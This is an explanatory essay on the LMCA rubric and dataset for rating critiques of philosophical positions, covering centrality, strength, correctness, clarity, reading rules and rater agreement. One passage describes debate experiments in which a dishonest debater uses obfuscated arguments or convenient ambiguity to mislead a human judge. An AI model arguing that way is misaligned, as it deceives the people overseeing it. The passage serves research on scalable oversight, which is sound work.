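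A larger dataset followed in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019). Crowd workers wrote most of its arguments, one for and one against a topic, and earned extra pay for good ones. Others then judged whether someone preparing a speech on the topic would probably use the argument as it stood. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023), which reused some of this material, reports that the earlier dataset has 30,497 arguments on 71 topics, more than 30 times the number of critiques in the LMCA draft.

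Collecting this many arguments meant accepting shallower ones. Each had to be between 35 and 210 characters long, which is enough room for the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument but not for the good one. Cooper and colleagues call the arguments in the IBM datasets relatively shallow and suggest that these datasets suited the AI systems of the time better than LMCA would have.

Gienapp and colleagues also used crowd workers, but showed them two arguments at a time and asked which was better. They thought people struggle to score an argument on its own, especially if they know little about the subject, because one person's "medium" may be another's "high". Their dataset, Webis-ArgQuality-20, has 1,271 arguments and 41,859 of these judgements, covering logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. According to Webis, the research group that publishes it, the arguments cover 20 topics and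 come from online debate portals.

The Bradley-Terry statistical model turns the comparisons into scores. It gives each argument a positive score, p, and assumes that argument i beats argument j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). An argument with a score of 3 should therefore beat one with a score of 1 in three comparisons out of four. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded judgements most likely.

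Comparing every pair of arguments takes a lot of work. With 32 arguments there are 496 pairs, so having five people judge each pair takes 2,480 judgements. Gienapp and colleagues tested their method on 20 topics of this size from an older dataset. Using 368 judgements per topic, they got a ranking that correlated at 0.92 with the ranking from all 2,480.

Pairwise comparisons show which of two arguments is better but not whether either is good, so the best of a poor set still ranks first. LMCA's raters instead give absolute ratings, and the instructions are meant to fix what the numbers mean. For example, a critique that refutes half of a position should get about 0.5 before any adjustment for factors such as clarity. LMCA's ranking score still has some of the advantages of pairwise judgements, without needing a person to make each comparison.

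The datasets closest to LMCA in the quality of their judges come from debating competitions. *DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) contains 256 speeches from 32 debates at prestigious tournaments, with the official judges' scores and rankings. A model has to read a whole debate, which averages 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and predict the results. The LMCA team adapted 18 positions from DebateBench and took another 6 from VivesDebate, whose debates were originally in Catalan and are all about whether surrogacy should be legal.

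Competition judges are experts, but they assess a speaker's whole performance under the rules of a contest. A speech may contain one excellent objection and several poor ones, and a single score doesn't distinguish them. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) tests models on a simpler version of this task. The model plays an audience member and rates an opening speech from only the topic and the transcript. It can judge how well the speaker makes the case, but the speaker has no opposing text to refute.

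Most of the earlier datasets attach an argument to a topic, such as whether we should abandon social media, rather than to a particular defence of one side. A rater can then say whether the argument is relevant and plausible, but not whether the other side has already answered it. Cooper and colleagues tied each critique to a position, which let raters judge this too, but meant finding a suitable text for every few critiques.

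### A few experts or a large crowd

The earlier datasets also differ in how many people rated each item. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) describes one with 70,000 units, each with five ratings from a pool of 776 crowd workers. In a later extension of Wachsmuth and colleagues' dataset, up to ten people rated each argument, from a group of 108 undergraduates with no experience in the field.

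Six people rated the 951 critiques in LMCA's draft, with an average of about 1.5 ratings per critique. Emery Cooper rated 946 of them, Caspar Oesterheld 211, Alexander Kastner 130, Linh Chi Nguyen 103, Lukas Gloor 43 and Lukas Finnveden 25. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported that Cooper had still rated all but 16 critiques, all of which Oesterheld had rated.

Relying mainly on one rater should keep the scale roughly the same throughout the dataset. If many people each rated a small share of the critiques, a difference between two ratings might only mean that one rater was stricter. But the main rater's blind spots also affect ratings throughout the dataset. Averaging ten people's ratings would cancel out some individual quirks, but not a weakness they all shared, such as being too impressed by confident writing.

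Expertise alone doesn't produce agreement either. Three experts rated Wachsmuth and colleagues' arguments on a scale with only three points, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 depending on the dimension. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of about 0 means agreement no better than chance. Gienapp and colleagues took this as evidence that even experts can't judge argument quality reliably. The LMCA team had reason to hope for more agreement because it asked a narrower question, wrote longer instructions and had raters discuss large disagreements.

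LMCA's raters also supplied some of the material. One of the positions is a blog post by Oesterheld, and team members wrote many of the long critiques rated as strong. The high ratings may reflect their skill at writing critiques. But a group that writes the kind of objection it finds convincing will also tend to rate such objections highly, even if nobody rates their own. Philosophers from outside the group could check this by rating a sample of the team's critiques mixed with other people's, without knowing who wrote which.

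## Centrality and strength: how much of the position a critique refutes

A critique can attack a claim that matters little to the position, or it can attack an important claim but refute little of it. LMCA rates these problems separately. Centrality is how much the position would lose if the attacked claims were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Both run from 0 to 1, and their product is the share of the position that the critique refutes.

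Cooper and colleagues' rubric, the written instructions for raters, defines centrality and strength in terms of credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Suppose the position is a single statement that a reader fully believes. A centrality of 0.4 means that if the attacked claims turned out to be false, the reader's credence in the statement should fall from 1 to 0.6. A strength of 0.5 means that the critique should lower a reader's credence in the attacked claims from 1 to 0.5. The product is 0.2, so the critique should leave the reader with 80 per cent of their original credence in the position.

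Raters have to imagine a reader who found the position compelling and hadn't yet thought of any objections. A rater might already have only 4 per cent credence in dualism, the view that the mind isn't physical. An objection that would halve the credence of anyone new to it would lower this rater's by only two percentage points, or not at all if the rater already knew it, but it would still refute half the position.

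### Calculating centrality

One example in the rubric is a position of the form "X is true. Y is true. X or Y implies Z. Therefore Z." Suppose that X and Y are independent, that each is 50 per cent likely, and that nothing else supports Z. Z is then false only if both are false, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so Z is 75 per cent likely. If a critique shows that X is false, Z depends on Y alone, and its probability falls from 75 to 50 per cent. The critique removes 25 of the 75 percentage points, so the centrality of attacking X is about 1/3.

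The centrality of a critique of X depends on how the position uses X. If the author is certain of Y and mentions X only as a minor hedge, refuting X changes almost nothing, so the centrality is close to 0. If Z required both X and Y, refuting either would refute the position, so the centrality would be 1. In the original example, a critique that attacks both X and Y also has a centrality of 1, because refuting both leaves nothing to support Z.

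This means you can't get the centrality of a combined attack by adding the centralities of its parts. Attacking X has a centrality of 1/3, and so does attacking Y, but attacking both has a centrality of 1. If one critic refutes X and another refutes Y, each critique refutes a third of the position, but a reader who accepts both has no reason left to believe Z.

Multiplying centrality by strength gives the right answer when a critique attacks a single claim. Suppose a critique only halves the reader's credence in X, from 0.5 to 0.25. The probability of Z falls from 0.75 to 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. This is a fall of one sixth, which equals a strength of 1/2 times a centrality of 1/3. If a critique halves the reader's credence in both X and Y, the probability of Z falls to 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375, about 42 per cent lower than before. The strength should therefore be about 0.42 rather than 1/2, although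 each claim has lost half its credibility. Raters can't be this precise about ordinary positions, which seldom state any probabilities, but the example shows what the ratings are meant to estimate.

Raters also have to read the position fairly literally. Suppose the position is only that the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates, resists tactical voting better than first-past-the-post, in which the candidate with the most votes wins. A critic replies that the single transferable vote is more likely to elect extremists. The centrality of this reply is 0, because the position doesn't include a recommendation to use either system. That is so even though people who hold the position often want to replace first-past-the-post, and the reply would matter to them.

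A critique can also be strong against a claim that isn't part of the position. One position in the rubric is that an AI agent's ability to remember everything makes it potentially very dangerous. The critic objects that such an agent isn't necessarily dangerous and describes a harmless one. If the example works, the critique's strength is fairly high, because it refutes the claim that perfect memory always makes an agent dangerous. Its centrality is very low, because the position is only that perfect memory could make an agent dangerous.

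### Critiques that partly fail

Many critiques make several points, and only some of them succeed. Suppose critique A attacks X and Y but refutes only X, while critique B attacks X alone and refutes it. B's strength is 1. Cooper and colleagues define A's strength as:

strength(A) = centrality(B) / centrality(A)

In the example with Z, A has a centrality of 1 because it attacks both claims, and B has a centrality of 1/3. A's strength is therefore 1/3. The product of centrality and strength is 1 × 1/3 = 1/3 for A and 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 for B. The two products would be equal with any other numbers too, because A's centrality times its strength always equals B's centrality. So the failed attack on Y doesn't lower the product.

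A's failed attack doesn't raise the product either. A rater who only counted claims would give A a strength of 0.5 for refuting one of two. A's product would then be 0.5, more than B's, so A would gain from an attack that failed. Counting can also make the score too low. If refuting X alone removed 80 per cent of a position, a critique that refuted X but failed against Y would get 0.5 when it deserved 0.8.

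For the same reason, raters have to judge strength against the claims that give the critique its centrality. Otherwise, a critic could attack one vital claim and one trivial claim, refute only the trivial one, and get full marks for both centrality and strength. If the trivial claim has a centrality of 0.05 and the two together have a centrality of 1, the critique's strength is only 0.05.

Bad arguments for a good point usually don't lower the product either. A critique that is nine tenths wrong arguments and one tenth a correct argument should generally get the same product as the correct argument alone, unless the extra material changes the meaning of the critique. For example, a sentence may look like a good objection until the next one shows that the author meant something else.

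This is reasonable if we want to know whether a position has been refuted, since one sound objection is enough. But the product would be a poor target for training a model to write critiques, because the model could list every objection it can generate without the failed ones lowering its score. LMCA's separate ratings for correctness and for keeping to a single issue do penalise this, though.

### Central but weak, or strong but marginal

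Critics rarely state exactly which claim they are attacking, so raters can often divide a critique's success between centrality and strength in more than one reasonable way. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a critic who says that approval voting is bad because it fails a certain criterion and that criterion is extremely important. Suppose approval voting does fail the criterion, but the criterion isn't important.

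One rater might take the target to be the claim that approval voting meets the important criteria. This claim is central, but the critique hardly damages it, so the rater might give a centrality of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1. Another rater might take the target to be the claim that approval voting meets this particular criterion. The critique refutes that claim, but the position depends little on it, so this rater might give a centrality of 0.1 and a strength of 0.9. The raters disagree only about which claim is the target, and the product of centrality and strength is 0.09 in both cases.

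Something similar happened with the objection about Alice, who has to think strategically about whether to vote for one candidate or two. Four people rated it:

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Lukas Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

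Cooper's and Finnveden's ratings differ by 0.27 on strength but by only about 0.02 on the product of centrality and strength. Finnveden may have read the critique as attacking a narrower claim and thought it almost completely refuted that claim. Oesterheld's product still differs from Finnveden's, because Oesterheld gave nearly the same centrality but a much lower strength. That looks more like a real disagreement about how well the objection works.

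This ambiguity is so common that the raters compare only the product of centrality and strength, and don't try to resolve disagreements about either one alone. To score models, Cooper and colleagues use a formula that compares all the ratings but includes centrality and strength only as their product, and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* does the same. The LMCA score that Epoch AI publishes compares only overall ratings, which the product affects because raters use it as their starting point for the overall rating. The team kept the two separate ratings because they help raters think about a critique and understand each other's ratings, and because some critiques aren't ambiguous.

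For those unambiguous critiques, comparing only the product of centrality and strength can hide a mistake. Suppose a critique attacks a vital claim and fails completely, so that its centrality is 1 and its strength is 0. A model that mistook it for a successful attack on an irrelevant claim would give it a centrality of 0 and a strength of 1. Both ratings would be wrong, but their product would still be correct.

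### What counts towards strength

Strength depends on the critic's reasons, not on how confident the critic sounds. "X is wrong" and "X may not hold" get the same strength if the same reasons follow. A critique that gives no reasons gets little or no strength. For example, "The position does not justify its claims" should generally get 0, because it doesn't identify a specific flaw.

A critic who picks out one unjustified claim in a long essay gives the reader more information, and the critique may deserve a slightly higher strength rating. But the rating should still be low if the critic doesn't explain the problem, unless the claim is obviously suspect. An argument that the claim is false should usually be rated much higher.

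Bare disagreement also gets a low score. If the position is that only 10 per cent of people have some property, and that this isn't many, a critic who replies that 10 per cent is quite a lot has to say why it's a lot in this context. An objection that a proposed policy could have other downsides should probably get 0 if it doesn't name any, because anyone who proposes a policy already knows that policies can have downsides.

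Appeals to authority receive no credit, particularly on philosophical questions. If the position is a defense of dualism, the objection that most philosophers reject dualism has a strength of 0 unless the critic also argues against dualism itself.

This rule is hard to reconcile with the definition of strength as a reduction in credence. Someone who finds dualism compelling and then learns that most philosophers reject it should probably become less confident. So strength must be only the part of the justified reduction in credence that comes from reasons about the subject itself. The restriction makes sense for a test of how well models judge arguments, because without it a model could do well on some critiques just by knowing what most experts think.

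An objection also loses some strength if the author could avoid it with a small and obvious change to the position. Cooper and colleagues make an exception for proposed methods and experiments. If a proposed technique for aligning AI systems has an obvious loophole, a critique that points it out should still get a high score, even if the loophole is easy to close. This may be because someone might use the technique as written.

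### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

The Aunt Dahlia argument shows how much two critiques of one position can differ in strength. Premise 1 is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and premise 2 is that all her beliefs are true.

One critique says that premise 1 is already normative, meaning that it makes a claim about what ought to be the case. The other says this about premise 2. If either critic is right, the author hasn't derived an "ought" from purely descriptive premises, and the position collapses. All three raters therefore gave both critiques a centrality of 1, which makes the product equal to the strength:

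| Rater | Attack on premise 1: strength | Attack on premise 1: overall | Attack on premise 2: strength | Attack on premise 2: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Emery Cooper | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The attack on premise 1 fails because someone who thinks there are no moral obligations can accept the premise, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. The mistake is easy to miss, and Claude Opus 4 gave this critique a strength of 0.9.

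The same moral sceptic can't also accept premise 2. If Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, then Bertie ought to marry Madeline. So the "ought" in the conclusion comes from premise 2, as the second critic points out.

A strength of 1 is still a bold rating, because philosophers have long disputed arguments of this kind. They disagree about Hume's Law, the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail normative conclusions. Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* lists more than a dozen philosophers who have defended some form of it and about as many who have rejected some form of it. Nelson's *More Bad News for the Logical Autonomy of Ethics* (2007) reports that Toomas Karmo discussed an argument like this one in 1988 and credited it to Danny Mond, and that Nelson independently developed a similar one in 1995. Karmo held that no argument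 from non-ethical premises to an ethical conclusion could be sound, that is, valid with all true premises. Nelson rejects Hume's Law, as does Maitzen's *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap* (1998).

Someone on their side could reply that premise 2 is just a general claim about one person's reliability. If Aunt Dahlia had beliefs only about the weather, it would have no moral implications. Maitzen defends a different argument in a similar way. As Nelson reports it, the premises are that some ethical sentences are true, and that either no ethical sentence is true or torturing babies just for fun is wrong. It follows that torturing babies just for fun is wrong. Maitzen says the first premise is a sentence about ethics and not an ethical sentence, because it doesn't entail that any particular thing has a moral property. They could try saying the same about the claim that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are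 true.

In a talk on Nelson's argument, Pigden (2026) defended a version of Hume's Law and concluded, much as the raters did, that the argument needs a normative premise on either of two views of truth. On the first view, calling a sentence true amounts to asserting it. Pigden holds that the argument is then valid, but that its premises use the word "ought" as well as mentioning it. On the second view, we don't officially know what a quoted sentence means, so the argument is invalid until we add a premise that itself uses "ought" substantively.

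Pigden's reasoning supports a high rating for the attack on premise 2, but a philosopher who agreed with Nelson might give it much less than 1. The attack on premise 1 seems to fail whether Pigden or Nelson is right. So the ranking of the two critiques is more certain than the exact rating of the better one.

### When the position is an argument

The credence definition works best when the position is a single statement. When the position is an argument, Cooper and colleagues measure the share of the argument's effect on credence that the critique removes. For example, if an argument raised a reader's credence in its conclusion from 40 to 80 per cent, a critique with a product of 0.5 should bring it back to 60.

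A critique's score can depend heavily on whether the position includes the argument or only its conclusion. Suppose someone argues that the Earth is round because their uncle says so. A critic who shows that the uncle knows nothing about the subject removes all the support the argument gave, so the product of centrality and strength is 1. If the position were only that the Earth is round, the same objection would deserve 0.

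The definition doesn't fully specify how to measure an update. Suppose an argument raises a reader's credence from 50 to 99 per cent, and a critique lowers it to 90. The critique has removed 9 of the 49 percentage points that the argument added, or 18 per cent. But we can also measure the update in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it's false. This is a natural choice because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds. The argument raised the odds from 1 to 99, and the critique lowered them to 9. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying the odds by the same factor is always an equal step, the critique has removed 1 − log 9 / log 99, or about 52 per cent of the update. So the same critique could score 0.18 or 0.52. The rubric's calculations use proportions of probability, which suggests the lower score, but Cooper and colleagues don't discuss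 the choice.

A critique can also lower a reader's credence by more than the argument raised it. If an argument raised credence from 40 to 60 per cent, and the critic then gave reasons against the conclusion that lowered it to 20, the critique would have removed twice what the argument added. The scale stops at 1, so this critique would get the same product as one that only showed the argument to be worthless.

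Some positions don't have one clear claim to assign a credence to. The text on approval voting calls it a compelling alternative to traditional systems, and it's hard to say what a credence of 0.65 in that would mean. A product of 0.35 makes more sense as a rough judgement that the critic has refuted about a third of the case. With a long essay, the rater may have to decide which of several conclusions matters most.

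These problems affect the exact numbers more than the ranking of critiques of the same position. When two critiques address the same argument, the one that leaves a given reader with a lower credence removes more of the update, whether we measure the update in percentage points or on the logarithmic scale. Comparisons between positions are less reliable, because refuting half of a one-line claim may not be the same achievement as refuting half of a twenty-page essay, even if both critiques get 0.5.

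## Correctness, clarity and the overall rating

A critic can refute a position while getting some of the facts wrong, or can say only true things that don't damage the position. The product of centrality and strength doesn't distinguish a careful refutation from a careless one, so LMCA's raters also rate each critique's correctness, clarity and two narrower features, and then give an overall rating.

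### Correctness

Correctness, scored from 0 to 1, is the share of what the critique says that is true. Every claim counts, even those that add nothing to the attack. Cooper and colleagues tell raters to weight each claim by its importance to the critique, not to the position. If a critic spends half the text on a false theory unrelated to the position, correctness should fall considerably, because the theory is a large part of the critique.

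A critique can be entirely correct and have no force. Suppose a critic responds to a defence of approval voting by saying that votes take longer to count under the single transferable vote than under first-past-the-post. That is true, so correctness is 1, but it has no bearing on approval voting. A critic can also sometimes gain correctness by hedging, since "X may be false" is a safer claim than "X is false" and hedging doesn't lower strength.

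A critique can also be decisive and partly wrong. The good critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument shows that the premise "All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true" already contains an "ought". If the critic had added that David Hume raised the is-ought problem in the nineteenth century, correctness should drop slightly, since Hume died in 1776. Strength would stay at 1 because the refutation doesn't depend on the date. However, a critique with a correctness of 0 must also have a strength of 0, since it contains no true reason for doubt.

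The weighting makes a large difference to the bad critique of the same argument. The critic claims that the argument is valid, that it doesn't get from "is" to "ought", and that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Only the last claim is false. The good critique includes the first two claims, and all three raters gave it a correctness of 1. A simple count would make the bad critique two-thirds correct, but Oesterheld gave it 0.2, and Cooper and Nguyen gave it 0. They evidently put nearly all the weight on the false claim, which is reasonable because it's the only reason the critic offers. Still, 0 is supposed to mean that every statement is wrong. Nguyen also gave the critique a strength of 0.1, which a correctness of 0 should rule out. The raters seem to use the scale more loosely than its wording suggests.

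Raters often can't tell whether a claim is true, and then they use their credence in it. If a critique makes two equally important claims, and the rater is sure of one and 60 per cent confident in the other, correctness is (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8. Raters should check mathematical and logical claims where practical. They need to check empirical claims only where this is easy, and can otherwise make an uninformed guess.

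This saves expert time, but it can penalise a judge model for being more accurate than the rater. Suppose a critic cites a false statistic that the rater considered 70 per cent likely to be right. A model that detects the error will give a lower correctness rating than the rater did, which will lower the model's score.

Some claims are partly subjective, such as the claim that a certain answer is intuitive. Raters judge these by combining their own intuition with a guess about the average person's. Raters can also be uncertain about contested moral claims. One position in the dataset is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, and a critic replies that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Four raters gave this critique between 0.75 and 0.87 for correctness, presumably because none was certain of everything it says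 about that right.

If part of a critique is too unclear for the rater to have any credence in it, the rater leaves that part out. If the whole critique is that unclear, its correctness defaults to 0.5. A rating of 0.5 can therefore mean that half the claims are false, that the rater has no idea whether any of them are true, or that the text is unintelligible. The clarity rating identifies the unintelligible critiques, but none of the seven ratings distinguishes a critique that is half wrong from one the rater couldn't check.

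*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* reprints an earlier, slightly different standard, under which a premise is acceptable if it is rationally worthy of being believed. A false premise supported by good evidence would meet that standard, but in LMCA it would lower correctness if the rater knew it was false. When the rater doesn't know whether the premise is true and has to rely on credence, the two standards are almost the same.

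### Clarity and arguments too tangled to check

Clarity is how well a reader can work out what a critique means after putting in some effort, not how easy it is to read. A dense but rigorous proof gets 1, even if it takes an hour to follow, because the reader ends up with no doubt about what it means. A critique gets about 0.8 if it's mostly understandable but has real ambiguities, and 0.5 if a reader can make out only its general direction. It gets 0 if it's nearly impossible to tell what the critic means, even for a reader who knows the subject.

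The older definition of clarity is broader than LMCA's. It requires the writer to use unambiguous language, avoid needless complexity and stay on the issue. In LMCA, a needlessly complicated critique can still get full marks for clarity if it has one definite meaning, and digressions count under a different rating.

Obfuscated arguments were part of the reason for rating clarity, and Cooper and colleagues consider them at least as serious a problem in philosophy as elsewhere. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes how the problem came up in experiments where an honest and a dishonest debater argued about physics questions in front of a human judge.

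Barnes and Christiano illustrate obfuscated arguments with an enormous number that is known not to be prime, though neither debater can find its factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that the enormous number has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has no prime factors. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims must be false, but can't say which without knowing where the factors are. The dishonest debater can then likewise say that the honest debater's proof must contain a mistake somewhere. This example is simplified, but they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

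The flaw in an argument like this wouldn't lower its clarity rating, which is 1 because both claims about X are perfectly precise. A longer argument of the same kind would also rate high on correctness, because nearly every step is true. If an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, a rater who checks 10 at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding the error. The rater can guard against this only by assigning little strength to reasoning they couldn't check, and the rubric has no explicit rule about that.

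The clarity rating does address a simpler trick that Barnes and Christiano also describe, in which a debater makes an ambiguous statement early on and later claims to have meant whatever is most convenient. They dealt with this by saving a copy of the debater when it made the statement, so that the opponent could later ask the copy what it had meant. An LMCA rater can't question a written critique this way, and can only mark it down for being ambiguous.

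Debate researchers have made some progress on the harder problem. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) describe rules under which an honest debater can win without needing much more computation than a dishonest opponent. Their result requires the problem to be stable, meaning roughly that small errors about its parts don't greatly change the overall answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) likewise describes the method as working for problems that people can break down in a sufficiently stable way. Philosophical problems may not be among them, since a slight change in one premise can reverse a conclusion.

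### Dead weight and single issue

Dead weight is the share of a critique that contributes nothing to its argument. It runs from 0 to 1 like the other ratings, but 0 is best. An example is the complaint that a position "doesn't engage with the nuanced complexities of the issue", if the critic never says which complexities or why they matter. Bad arguments don't count as dead weight, because the critic is at least trying to refute something. An extra sentence of explanation doesn't count either.

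It can be hard to tell dead weight from an irrelevant objection. Cooper and colleagues suggest considering whether a reasonable person could take the point as an attack on the position, and whether the critic seems to. A critic might therefore turn dead weight into a failed objection by adding "and this refutes the position" after it, which would improve the critique's dead-weight rating without making the critique any better.

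The single-issue rating is 1 if the critique makes one objection and 0 if it clearly makes two or more independent ones. Suppose the position is that A and B are both true and together imply C. A critique that attacks both A and B gets 0, because refuting either would be enough. If A or B alone would imply C, the same critique gets 1, because refuting the argument requires both attacks. This rating describes the critique rather than grading it, and two good objections can be more useful than one.

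### The overall rating

The overall rating is a judgement of how good the critique is, all things considered. Raters start from the product of centrality and strength, then adjust it for how insightful, clear and precise the critique is, and for any errors or irrelevant material. The rubric describes three points on the scale:

- **1:** the critique refutes the position and is otherwise of high quality.
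- **0.5:** the critique is a significant problem for the position and has no extremely obvious answer. A critique that refutes the position but has other serious faults can also get 0.5.
- **0:** the critique is no real problem for the position, or is too unclear to make sense of.

In the rubric's examples, faults can lower the overall rating much more than good qualities can raise it. Insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6. A perfect refutation that the reader has to dig out of vague, rambling and mistaken prose might get 0.5 instead of 1.

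The example of the muddled refutation is open to dispute. If we only want to know whether to give up the position, the muddled refutation should rank above a well-written critique that removes 60 per cent of the case, because it still refutes the position. The overall rating puts the well-written critique first, which makes more sense if the aim is to train models to write useful criticism, because readers may miss a refutation hidden among mistakes. The rater can also penalise the same fault twice. If it's unclear whether a critic is making a good argument or a bad one, the rater will probably already have lowered the strength score, and may then take off more for lack of clarity.

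The adjustments can be small. Cooper and colleagues print five critiques with a total of 18 sets of ratings, and no overall rating differs from the product of centrality and strength by more than about 0.08. The largest difference is in Oesterheld's rating of the approval-voting critique, where the product is 0.21 and the overall rating is 0.29. But all five critiques were clear and had no dead weight, so there was little to deduct for.

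The limit on credit for good writing matters because judge models can score bad critiques far too highly. Before its training, the model in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* gave the very weak model-written critiques an average of 0.72, a score the rubric would not allow them however well they were written.

*Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) describes the overall score given by Wachsmuth and colleagues' experts as a subjective weighting of 14 other dimensions, so two experts could agree on all 14 and still differ on the overall score. Yet the experts agreed more about overall quality than about any of the 14 dimensions, and least about emotional appeal. This is some evidence against the idea that people find it easier to judge one feature of an argument than the whole, though it may only show that emotional appeal is especially hard to judge.

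### Rules for reading

Several ratings depend on how the rater interprets the position. Raters must read it fairly literally, which favors critics who respond to the actual text but can lower the ratings of critics who correctly guess why the author cares about the question.

Philosophers often recommend a more generous way of reading, called the principle of charity. According to Stevens's *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, the principle requires us to interpret an argument as offering stronger reasons when the wording and background make that plausible, even if our first impression was different. In the example of the single transferable vote, a charitable reader might take the objection about extremists as a warning against adopting the system, which would give the critique some point.

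The literal rule keeps readers from attributing to an author a premise the author never accepted. Walton and Reed, as Lewiński reports in *The Paradox of Charity*, object that charitable readers often do this when they supply an argument's missing premises. The rule also makes two readers more likely to rate the same argument.

When a position is ambiguous even if read literally, raters should give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. Suppose a critique completely refutes the position on one reading and fails on another. If the readings are equally plausible, the average strength would be 0.5, but Cooper and colleagues want a very low score. If the reading that favours the critic is 80 per cent likely, the average would be 0.8, and the score should be somewhat lower, perhaps 0.7.

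This rule discourages critics from picking whichever reading is easiest to attack and rewards those who answer every plausible one. But it also protects vague authors. "Morality is relative" might mean only that moral beliefs vary between societies, or that no society's morality is better than another's. A critic who refutes only the bolder claim could get little credit, even though the author's wording suggests it.

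Lewiński argues that this is a general difficulty with charity. An argument has two sides, so a reader who is charitable to one easily becomes uncharitable to the other. Lewiński proposes using charity only when doubt about meaning can't be resolved, and only toward one side, chosen by context. LMCA's rule also favors one side, giving the position the benefit of the doubt. This is defensible for a benchmark that tests whether critiques succeed, but a low rating may reflect ambiguity in the position more than any mistake by the critic.

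Raters also give less weight to points that are "priced in", meaning points that are compatible with the position and obvious to anyone who would write it. For example, the objection that a policy could have unnamed downsides is usually priced in. It isn't if the author wrote that we should adopt any policy with a certain advantage, because that author seems to have forgotten that policies can have downsides. This practice favors critics who contribute something new, but raters have to guess what an imaginary author knows, and their guesses sometimes differ.

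Finally, raters have to imagine a reader who is new to every objection, so a famous objection can be rated as strong as an original one. This is fair to the critic, and it stops experts from giving low ratings to good arguments they are tired of. But many famous objections have famous replies, and an objection that looks powerful to a newcomer may look weak to someone who knows the replies. The rubric doesn't specify whether the imagined reader knows them, and Cooper and colleagues say they may add guidance about background knowledge.

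The prompt given to the models in the draft's ranking results described the overall rating, including the three points on the scale, but left out the instructions on literal reading, ambiguity and priced-in points. A model that read a position charitably could therefore lose marks for breaking a rule it hadn't been given. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* used its own shortened rubric because the prompt for all seven ratings wasn't available, and it warns that its scores aren't comparable with the published ones.

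## How the ratings are made and how closely raters agree

LMCA's raters first rate each critique alone. They see the critique and the position it responds to, but not who or what wrote the critique or how others rated it. Critiques of the same position normally appear one after another. Cooper and colleagues report that rating a short critique of a short position takes about 5 to 15 minutes on average, and longer texts take longer. At ten minutes each, rating all 1,461 critiques in the August 2026 version once would take over 240 hours.

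For some early ratings, raters could see a critique's source and the tags that the team had attached to it. Most of the tags were harmless, such as the name of a topic, but the team later began to use some that could have influenced the ratings, so it hid the tags as well as the source.

When two raters give a critique widely different ratings, they discuss it. If one of them overlooked something, such as a possible reading of the position, that person can add a new rating with a comment explaining the change. The dataset also keeps the original rating, so researchers can compare ratings from before and after a discussion.

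Emery Cooper, the primary rater, also compared her ratings with those of the strongest judge models and rechecked the biggest disagreements. This finds mistakes with little effort, but it could bias the ratings towards those models even if every correction is right. Suppose Cooper misjudges 20 critiques out of 100, and a model misjudges 30, including 10 of the same ones in the same way. They disagree on 30 critiques, of which Cooper got 10 wrong and the model got 20 wrong. Cooper rereads all 30 and corrects her 10 mistakes, but she doesn't recheck the 10 critiques they both misjudged, because their ratings agree. She and the model now disagree on only 20 critiques, so the model appears to be wrong 20 per cent of the time, when the true figure is still 30 per cent.

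A model that Cooper didn't consult gains less from this. Suppose another model also misjudges 30 critiques but shares only 3 of Cooper's remaining 10 mistakes. It will disagree with her on 27 + 7 = 34 critiques, and so look much worse than the first model although it's equally good. Choosing critiques on which judge models disagree creates the opposite bias, against the models used to choose them. If Cooper consulted those same models, the two biases may partly cancel out.

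The real effect is probably smaller than in the example, since Cooper checked only her largest disagreements this way. On one subset of the data, she rechecked nearly all of her ratings with the models' judgements available, and her impression was that rereading helped much more than seeing those judgements. But she didn't recheck the critiques without the models, so her impression is the only evidence. Because the dataset keeps the original ratings, someone with access could test the effect by scoring models against Cooper's first ratings and then against her revised ones. If the models she consulted gained more than the others, that would suggest a bias.

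### Other experts' ratings of the same critiques

The totals that Cooper and colleagues gave in August 2026 imply that at least 782 critiques, more than half of those in LMCA, have only one rating, so it matters whether another expert would have rated them similarly.

In the September 2025 draft, Cooper and colleagues compared three other raters with Cooper using the custom weighted loss, which is a weighted average of the absolute differences between two sets of ratings. A loss of 0 means that the ratings are identical, and a loss of 0.1 means that they are typically about a tenth of the scale apart. The last column gives the loss of GPT-5, then the best model, on the same critiques:

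| Rater | Critiques | Rater's loss against Cooper | GPT-5's loss against Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 ± 0.016 | 0.208 ± 0.018 |
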